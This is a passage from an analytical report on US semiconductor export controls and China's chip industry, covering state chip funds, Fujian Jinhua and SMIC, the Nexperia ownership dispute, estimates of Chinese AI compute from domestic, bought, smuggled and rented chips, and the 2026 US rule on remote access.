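The controls on machines also had large gaps. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, matched unilateral American controls with monthly trade data on the same products. American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. The study covers short-term trade and doesn't measure Chinese chip output, and some of the extra purchases may have been stockpiling. But it suggests that Chinese fabs gained a protected market while they could still buy many of the machines they needed.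 Those conditions were about as favorable to the fabs as possible, so they are little guide to what would happen if both chips and machines were blocked.

American toolmakers lose sales under the controls, which may slow their progress and make it easier for China to catch up. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites an April 2024 New York Fed finding that controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the protected technology.

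### What China had planned already

The first round of Beijing's chip fund and the 70% self-sufficiency target both came years before the restrictions on Huawei. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues that the controls backfired by provoking China to spend more, and cites the fund's three rounds of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. But it dates the controls from 2018, so they can't have prompted the first round.

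Export controls may explain part of the fund's third round. The second round was 32% larger than the first. At the same rate of growth, the third would have been about $38 billion, so the controls might account for the other $9 billion. This estimate is very rough, partly because the second round came after the 2018 controls on Fujian Jinhua and may have been partly a reaction to them. Beijing has since reportedly planned a further package that could reach $70 billion.

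Older chips are another comparison, because American controls mostly don't cover them. Chinese capacity for them grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. So Chinese chipmaking can expand quickly without a ban. The bans still had some influence, since CSIS reports that Chinese buyers switched to domestic chips partly as a hedge against future controls. They also switched because of government mandates and because the chips had improved.

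Electric cars also support Feith's argument that China builds strong industries without such controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how Tesla's arrival in China helped local suppliers grow and improve. Those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors, which also employ many of its early Chinese staff. CSIS doesn't claim that controls would certainly have prevented this. But anyone who argues that bans create Chinese competitors has to explain why open trade did so too. It is harder for China to learn chipmaking through open trade, because a foreign carmaker has to bring its suppliers' skills to China to build cars there, while Nvidia can sell chips in China without teaching anyone to make them.

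### Guaranteed customers

The bans have helped Chinese chipmakers most clearly by making buyers accept worse chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that controls convinced Chinese companies that self-sufficiency in chips was "no longer optional", and says Huawei executives openly acknowledge American policy's role. TrendForce expects the foreign share of the AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

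Washington partly reversed its policy by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which provided a test of whether the ban had been keeping buyers away. Chinese companies did not return to Nvidia in large numbers, mainly because Beijing discouraged them. The earlier bans may have done lasting damage to trust in American suppliers, or Beijing may be able to create a protected market at will, without Washington's help. Both explanations are probably partly true. Companies were still planning around the H200 in late 2026. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that some would have to revise their plans after shipments stopped, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

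Beijing's behaviour is also mixed evidence. In 2025 its negotiators asked for relief from the HBM controls, which they probably would not have done if they thought the controls were helping. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, neither side's summary of the talks mentioned export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Beijing had grown more confident in its own chips. But there may be a simpler reason for the omission, since the American trade representative said his side had ruled out negotiating over national security controls.

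### The 2026 study of "chokepoints"

Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026) reports on a Morgan Stanley study that found American restrictions had helped China remove weak points in its supply chains. The study is based on 229 companies listed on the Star Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

Star Market listings are weak evidence that export controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. A listing means that investors have put money into a company, which may still be years from making a product that replaces an import. The Star Market also opened only in July 2019, two months after Huawei went on the Entity List, so it offers no earlier period for comparison. Beijing created it to finance this kind of company, and many of them might have listed there without any controls. To separate the effect of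 the controls from that of Beijing's support, a study would have to compare products that Washington restricted with similar ones that it didn't, and measure how much of each China made before and after the restrictions.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports export controls, says that good controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier AI and raise its costs. That could be true even if China gained hundreds of new suppliers, because it could still have fewer good AI chips than it would have had with open trade. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

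### The proposal for 80% by 2030

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) cites a March 2026 Nikkei report that 13 Chinese chip executives had proposed raising self-sufficiency in chips to 80% by 2030. The proposal responds to Beijing's new Five-Year Plan but is not a government target. Nikkei's sources put the 2024 rate at 33%, less than half the old target for 2025.

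To reach 80%, the rate would have to rise by about eight percentage points a year. Khan and Flynn estimated it at 15% in 2018. If that estimate is comparable with the 2024 figure, the rate rose by only three points a year over that period, and at that pace it would be about 51% in 2030. The definitions differ, so the historical pace could be somewhat higher or lower, but the executives are proposing a large acceleration. The 80% covers all chips, so China could reach it mostly with older ones.

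For equipment, the executives aim to build and test a 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese machines, and to achieve stable production at 14 nm, presumably also with Chinese machines, since SMIC has long made 14 nm chips with foreign ones. The toolmaker AMEC has already shown equipment for 5 nm chips at a trade fair in China whose sponsors included Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. But Nikkei still sees a notable gap in lithography. SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips made with imported machines by 2022, so even if the executives meet their goal, an all-Chinese 7 nm line would reach testing about eight years later.

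## The difference between making chips and controlling a chip industry

A country makes chips if its fabs produce working ones, but it controls a chip industry only if other countries can't stop its production and it can stop theirs. As long as SMIC's 7 nm lines depend on imported machines, officials in Washington, The Hague and Tokyo can interfere with all of its advanced chip production.

### A test for each

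It is easier to check whether a country makes chips than whether it controls a chip industry. A country makes chips if its fabs turn out enough working ones to sell in volume, and the same test applies to the machines and materials at other stages. Laboratory samples don't count, and neither do chips whose silicon came from a foreign fab.

The test for control is an imagined cut-off, tried in both directions. Suppose every foreign supplier stopped selling to a country tomorrow. How long would its factories go short? Then suppose the country stopped selling to foreigners, and ask the same about them. A rough measure is

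months without supply = months needed to find a replacement − months of stock

If the formula gives zero or less, the cut-off achieves little. China has no stockpile of EUV machines, and years after the Dutch ban it still has no replacement a fab could use. Its stockpile of HBM lasted about two years, by which time CXMT was making a poor replacement in small amounts. The formula leaves out quality and price, so it understates the damage when the replacement is worse.

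The table applies both tests to the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China.

| Stage | Who makes it in volume | Who can cut others off | What could stop the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | United States | little, in the short term |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands, often at Washington's urging | losing light sources from California or mirrors from Germany |
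| Other chipmaking tools | United States, and increasingly China | United States, if Japan joins in | for Chinese makers, losing foreign parts |
| Advanced logic chips | Taiwan; the United States on a smaller scale; China at 7 nm | Taiwan, and the United States through its rules | losing foreign tools, parts or service |
| Older chips and their packaging | China, Taiwan and the United States | China, for some parts and some months | losing wafers from abroad |
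| Rare earth processing | China | China | little, in the short term |

None of the four controls the industry outright. The United States comes closest, but American companies depend on Taiwanese fabs, Dutch lithography machines and Chinese rare earths. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, yet a US rule made TSMC stop supplying Huawei in 2020. The Netherlands makes one machine that nobody can replace, but the US government strongly influences who may buy it. China makes something at nearly every stage, but foreign governments can still slow its progress at the most advanced stages.

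### Fabs that other countries could stop

In 2018, Fujian Jinhua was making chips but had no control over whether it could continue. The government founded it in 2016 to make DRAM with technology from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and it bought most of its equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. Within about two years it had 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers a month. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes engineers from ASML and KLA teaching Jinhua's staff to use the machines on the factory floor.

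The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gave a security reason and an economic one, that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. According to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, the toolmakers' staff left at once, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent went back to Taiwan, and Jinhua expected to halt production by March 2019 as its imported materials ran out. Jinhua still had its building and machines, but it had enough materials for four or five months and no other supplier.

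When the United States restricted exports to the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, the analyst Linley Gwennap told Reuters that building a leading-edge fab without American equipment was "pretty much impossible" (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*). Later bans have had weaker effects. The Chinese flash memory maker YMTC has worked without American tools or servicing since 2022, and CXMT has been unable to buy American tools since January 2025, Paul Triolo writes in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Both kept producing because they already knew how to run their own processes when the bans came, while Jinhua was still learning from UMC, and because Chinese toolmakers had more to offer by then. The ban set Jinhua back by years, but it has recovered, and Triolo lists it among four Chinese firms due to raise memory output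 in 2026.

SMIC is less exposed than Jinhua was, because it has the know-how and owns the machines. Triolo estimates that SMIC has enough ASML immersion machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, split between two fabs in Shanghai. At 2,900 wafers a month per machine, the rate in the earlier example, that would take about 24 machines, which is plausible because SMIC reportedly had well over 30 by 2023.

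No government can take those machines back, but they need spare parts and regular adjustment. In the earlier example, each machine ran 80% of the time. If SMIC lost ASML's help and they ran only 60% of the time, the same machines would process about 52,000 wafers a month, a quarter fewer. SMIC could also strip some machines for parts to repair others. Its output would probably fall over several years, which would give Chinese suppliers time to learn to make the parts. Few outsiders know how much of the upkeep SMIC's engineers can already do.

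The Ascend 910C depended on foreign suppliers even more directly. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The logic wafers reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them from TSMC. Washington has since put Sophgo on the Entity List, which closes that route. According to American Affairs, Beijing put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei-designed chips for a third party.

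So the 910C is evidence of Huawei's design skill, but it is very little evidence about Chinese fabs. It also exposes a weakness in the 2020 US rule, which was already in force when TSMC made dies for Huawei. A licensing rule works only if the foundry knows who the real customer is.

### Control without the best fabs

American power over the industry comes less from fabs than from the foreign direct product rules, which can apply to a chip even if all the work on it is done abroad. Foreign foundries obey these rules because they can't run their fabs without American tools.

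In December 2024 the United States used the same method on makers of chipmaking equipment, extending its controls to equipment that companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore make with American technology (Fortune, 2024). A Singaporean firm may therefore need American permission to sell a machine it makes in Singapore to a Chinese fab.

This kind of control lasts only while foreigners need the American inputs. Design software gives the United States strong leverage because every advanced chip design passes through it, but copies already in use keep working after sales stop. According to Triolo in American Affairs, Huawei's HiSilicon probably has the full source code of one major vendor's design tools. Chipmaking tools also give the United States strong leverage, until a foundry can buy equally good ones elsewhere. If Chinese toolmakers start winning customers in Southeast Asia or the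 Middle East, fabs there will have less reason to obey Washington's rules.

China's leverage comes from rare earths, older chips and packaging. The damage from a cut-off would depend on how long buyers took to replace the supply, so China's large market shares alone are a poor guide to it. Most older chips come from outside China, but a carmaker would have to find a matching part, test it and join the queue at another factory, and carmakers tend to hold only a few weeks of stock. Rare earths are harder to replace because new processing plants take years to build.

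Beijing has also begun to copy American methods. In October 2025 it announced a rule that would have required licences for goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule a few weeks later as part of a truce with Washington. The truce also covered exports from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker that the Dutch and Chinese governments had both been trying to control.

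### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It began as part of the Dutch electronics company Philips, and the Chinese firm Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). No government had the whole production process on its own territory. The wafers came from fabs in Hamburg and Manchester. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, then handled about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

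The dispute grew partly out of an American rule. In September 2025 Washington was extending its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on its lists. Nexperia's only shareholder was Yuching, a holding company belonging to Wingtech, so the rule would have applied to Nexperia. Nexperia had promised the Dutch government to change its governance because of the rule but didn't, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The government had also received warnings that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company of his own.

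On 30 September the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it became law in 1952. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Nexperia's own chief legal officer separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang and handed all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. The judges pointed to very large wafer orders that Nexperia had placed with a struggling Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the ministry insists that it had no part in the court case.

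Beijing retaliated in the first half of October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plants in China. Honda had to stop making some cars and Mercedes-Benz went looking for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month. The resulting trade deal, to which the Netherlands was not a party, included a Chinese commitment to let the chips out. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling the suspension a constructive step.

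By then, Nexperia's five Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that headquarters removed the subsidiaries from its accounts as of 1 October 2025 and took one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, more than half of its $2.04 billion revenue.

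Each half then began replacing what the other had supplied. Nexperia China started looking for wafers in the last quarter of 2025, brought in Chinese manufacturers that use larger 12-inch wafers, and reached trial production about nine months later, in July and August 2026. In November its chief executive, John Chang, announced that the company's local supply chain now ran from design to finished chips, though it was still moving existing products over. He said delivery times for some components had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips* (2026). The Dutch half has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

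The lawsuits have become as tangled as the supply chain:

- In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.
- In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and the return of its control.
- In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.
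- In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion and says it covers the building of a separate supply chain in China.
- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech is appealing and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

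The court-appointed officials who now oversee Nexperia are looking for investors. Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" plan, which would leave it the Chinese companies and give outside investors control of the rest, and that it rejected the plan as expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny preparing to divide the company, but say Wingtech's actions have in effect already separated the Chinese half. The Dongguan freeze would prevent a formal division of the Chinese assets before August 2029 unless the court lifted it.

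The dispute has badly hurt both Wingtech and Nexperia. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia's shares, but it had no power over the fabs in Hamburg and Manchester once a Dutch court had taken away its votes. The court likewise had no power over operations in Dongguan. Each government could keep the factories and staff on its own side and stop the other half of the company from operating for a while. Because the chips were simple, that meant months, whereas a ban on EUV machines has held for seven years.

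### How far China has got

China's clearest progress towards control is in chipmaking tools. Bernstein estimates that domestic makers will receive 28% of Chinese spending on these tools in 2026 and 52% in 2028. Triolo writes in American Affairs that by 2028 every new fab in China will probably be able to run with half of its tools made domestically, even without government support, which would have been "inconceivable in 2022".

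When Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment spending is rising, their share in the latest year is higher than their share of the equipment installed in fabs. Suppose that Chinese fabs spend the same amount on equipment each year from 2022 to 2028, and that domestic toolmakers get 15% of it in each of the first four years, then 28%, 40% and 52%. They will have supplied only about 26% of the equipment bought over the seven years, measured by value. Their share of the number of machines may be higher, because Chinese tools tend to be cheaper.

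A high average can also hide a gap in one type of tool. Every wafer has to pass through every type, so a fab that bought 80% of its equipment in China could still have to stop production if the other 20% was lithography and the spare parts ran out. The number of tool types for which China has no workable substitute would be a better measure of control, but nobody publishes a reliable count.

Huawei is doing much to close these gaps. Triolo describes it as the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, plus some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. Toolmakers need a fab that will spoil wafers to test unproven machines. Commercial fabs are very reluctant to do this, but Huawei can arrange it. SiCarrier, a toolmaker controlled by the Shenzhen city government, tests its machines at Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen fab in the same network. HiSilicon supplies design expertise. Yuliangsheng,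 a lithography firm half owned by SiCarrier, has a domestic immersion machine in trials at SMIC. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of roughly 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain, including tools, by 2028. Triolo thinks that is attainable only in some areas.

Other Chinese firms resent the arrangement. Huawei's companies poach their engineers, and Beijing has pressed SMIC to give most of its advanced capacity to Huawei's designs. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency back Huawei, while the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worries that Huawei has too much influence. SiCarrier's revenue and customers remain unverified. In October 2025, after a Shenzhen official had hinted at a big surprise, SiCarrier presented software for designing circuit boards. A coordinator as powerful as Huawei can get a fab to use a weak tool it would otherwise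 have rejected. This speeds up learning if the tool improves but wastes wafers if it doesn't.

The Shenzhen fab is also meant to test an all-Chinese set of advanced tools, and so to prepare for the 7 nm line that chip executives want to build and test by 2030. For now, Huawei's fabs use some ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, and Triolo expected the fabs to struggle into 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm. He concludes that Washington's chokepoint strategy has failed, but his evidence supports only the narrower claim that it created determined Chinese competitors in most types of tool. He describes the day when Chinese firms will be free of American constraints as "still quite distant".

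A successful 7 nm line would give China control of that generation of chips, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for the next. Beyond a certain density, a fab needs EUV lithography, which uses masks that only specialised electron-beam machines can write. The leading suppliers of these machines are IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare in Japan. Triolo found no Chinese company with a comparable machine proven in production.

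## Buying, smuggling or renting chips instead of making them

With Chinese fabs still behind, Chinese AI companies were getting about two-thirds of their usable computing power from foreign chips by the spring of 2026. They had bought these chips legally, smuggled them into the country or rented them in data centres abroad. The US government has since moved against renting and smuggling, while the Chinese government has discouraged buying.

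### Where the computing power comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of what the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
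| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. The figure for rentals is the least reliable because the analyst, Aqib Zakaria, added up known and suspected leases, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. Its author admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the match provides only mild support.

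The table probably makes China look more self-reliant than it was. Huawei's Ascend 910C accounts for 499,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic row, but many 910Cs had Taiwanese logic dies and South Korean memory. Moving the 910C out of that row would cut the domestic share from 32% to about 14%. The H100e unit also undercounts the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China with little computing power but fast memory. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but Zakaria thinks it may beat an H100 at running finished models.

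A later estimate by the Institute for Progress has a similar amount of rented computing power but gives renting a smaller share, mostly because its total is larger. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. ServerNews reports that the institute's total is equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips, with about 1 million of that rented. Before Washington restricted renting, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, with American designs making up about 65% of the total.

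Rented chips matter more for training than their share of Chinese computing power suggests. Chinese labs can probably use distant data centres for large training runs, because the chips doing the training sit next to each other and the engineers can be anywhere. In April, Zakaria thought the delay in sending data would prevent this. Seven months later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rentals made up a fifth of all Chinese computing power but a third of what labs could use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs can only rent or smuggle.

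### The evidence on smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of the computing power physically inside China, and the top of the range would be most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia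 counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it.

The next step is to correct the alleged total:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing ones and all the others reached China, the alleged total falls to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. The true total is then about 610,000 if investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI simulated these cases and got a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

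Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI chose 25% as its median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other method starts from sales within China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors advertise openly. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, and blending the two methods gave 660,000.

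Epoch AI's estimate is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 452,000, but the two are not fully independent, because both build on a 2024 study of the Chinese grey market by the think tank CNAS. They differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

Smuggling may already be declining. Investigators have broken up several large operations, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

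### What a buyer gets for the money

People buy smuggled Nvidia chips because they are better value for many kinds of work. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. The last column uses twice the normal price for a smuggled B300, the highest markup that Epoch AI considers likely.

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Smuggled B300 |
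|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 4-bit operations a second, per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.17 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 0.1 GB/s |

At its normal price, a B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend, and a smuggled B300 still provides 1.7 times as much. Huawei would have to cut the Ascend's price to about $5,900 to match the normally priced B300 on this measure. The Ascend provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a normally priced B300 and twice as much as a smuggled one.

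Memory bandwidth matters most for running finished models, so a company that mainly does that has a reasonable case for buying Huawei's chips. The case is much weaker for a company that trains large models. Nvidia also has better software, which is an advantage for both uses.

### The H20 and the H200

The US tightened its limits on chip performance in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth nearly $18 billion, before the US began requiring a licence to export them in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia sold no H20s inside China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

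Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20 itself, and sales did not resume.

The United States also loosened its controls on the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which argued against selling it. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case. Exporters had to show that American buyers would not lose out, and the chips had to go through independent testing in the United States. The US government also charged 25% on the sales. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in the same month Congress was becoming more interested in restricting cloud access, and calls the combination a mixed signal.

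TrendForce expected China's cloud companies to buy the H200 aggressively if sales went well, I-Connect007 reported. Beijing instead blocked most imports to push companies towards domestic chips. It made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland if the shortage gets worse.

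### What companies want and what Beijing wants

Chinese companies kept trying to get the H200 after Beijing discouraged it. In November 2026, the US House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would provide about 1.12 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

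A company that buys an H200 gets a better chip immediately, while most of the harm from Huawei's lost order falls on others. Beijing therefore has a reason to want companies to buy Huawei's chips even when the H200 is the better commercial choice for them.

This supports the view that China might not bother to make its own chips, but only as it applies to Chinese companies. Many of them would buy or rent chips from abroad if left alone. The Chinese government has been willing to give up computing power to prevent that.

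Beijing has not cut off all access to foreign chips, though. It blocked H200s at the border while Chinese companies rented better chips abroad, and officials often ignored grey-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware. The day after Washington moved against renting, China's Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the measure, Global Times reported. Refusing the H200 was easier for Beijing while its companies could still rent Blackwells in Malaysia. If the new rule works, refusing will be harder, and what Beijing does with the chips in Hong Kong will be a good test of how much it is prepared to give up.

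### Washington's rule on renting

Until November 2026, renting appeared to be legal. BIS had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres for Chinese customers then multiplied in Southeast Asia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 chips with a Japanese provider. Tan suggests that Washington might have left the route open because it gave a view of Chinese AI work and let Washington keep the threat of cutting off access, which it can carry out only once.

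By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November makes three main changes, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out:

- **Remote access.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a small amount of computing power, directly or through intermediaries. Data centres that already do this must get a licence within 90 days to continue.
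- **Added countries.** Advanced chips need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales every month.
- **Foundry access.** Foundries and packaging companies can no longer clear an advanced chip for a Chinese designer by certifying for themselves that it is not a restricted data-centre chip. In general, BIS must have approved or authorised the designer.

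BIS set the threshold for remote access at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, at roughly 2.5 H100e each, would come to more than seven times the threshold. The limit covers data centres that run models as well as those that train them, and linked data centres count as one.

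The rule change for foundries affects Chinese chip designers that still used factories abroad. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. The AI chip designers Biren, Iluvatar and Enflame all say they work with domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. But shares in Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX fell to their lowest since listing. Any designer that loses its foreign foundry will have to compete for SMIC's advanced capacity, which is already scarce. The rule could therefore reduce the supply of both Chinese-designed and American chips in the short run, while giving Chinese foundries more customers.

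### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected one of Megaspeed's sites. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed the listing for months.

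Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that its founder, Alice Huang, left in August 2025.

The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has announced no charges.

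Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks the listing will have little effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS left out a designation that would have extended the listing to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the gap is limited to weaker chips, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

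### Early effects on Chinese companies

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come later. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle had also cancelled a reported five-year deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips, after American officials raised concerns. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years and that it would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Both companies probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best domestic ones.

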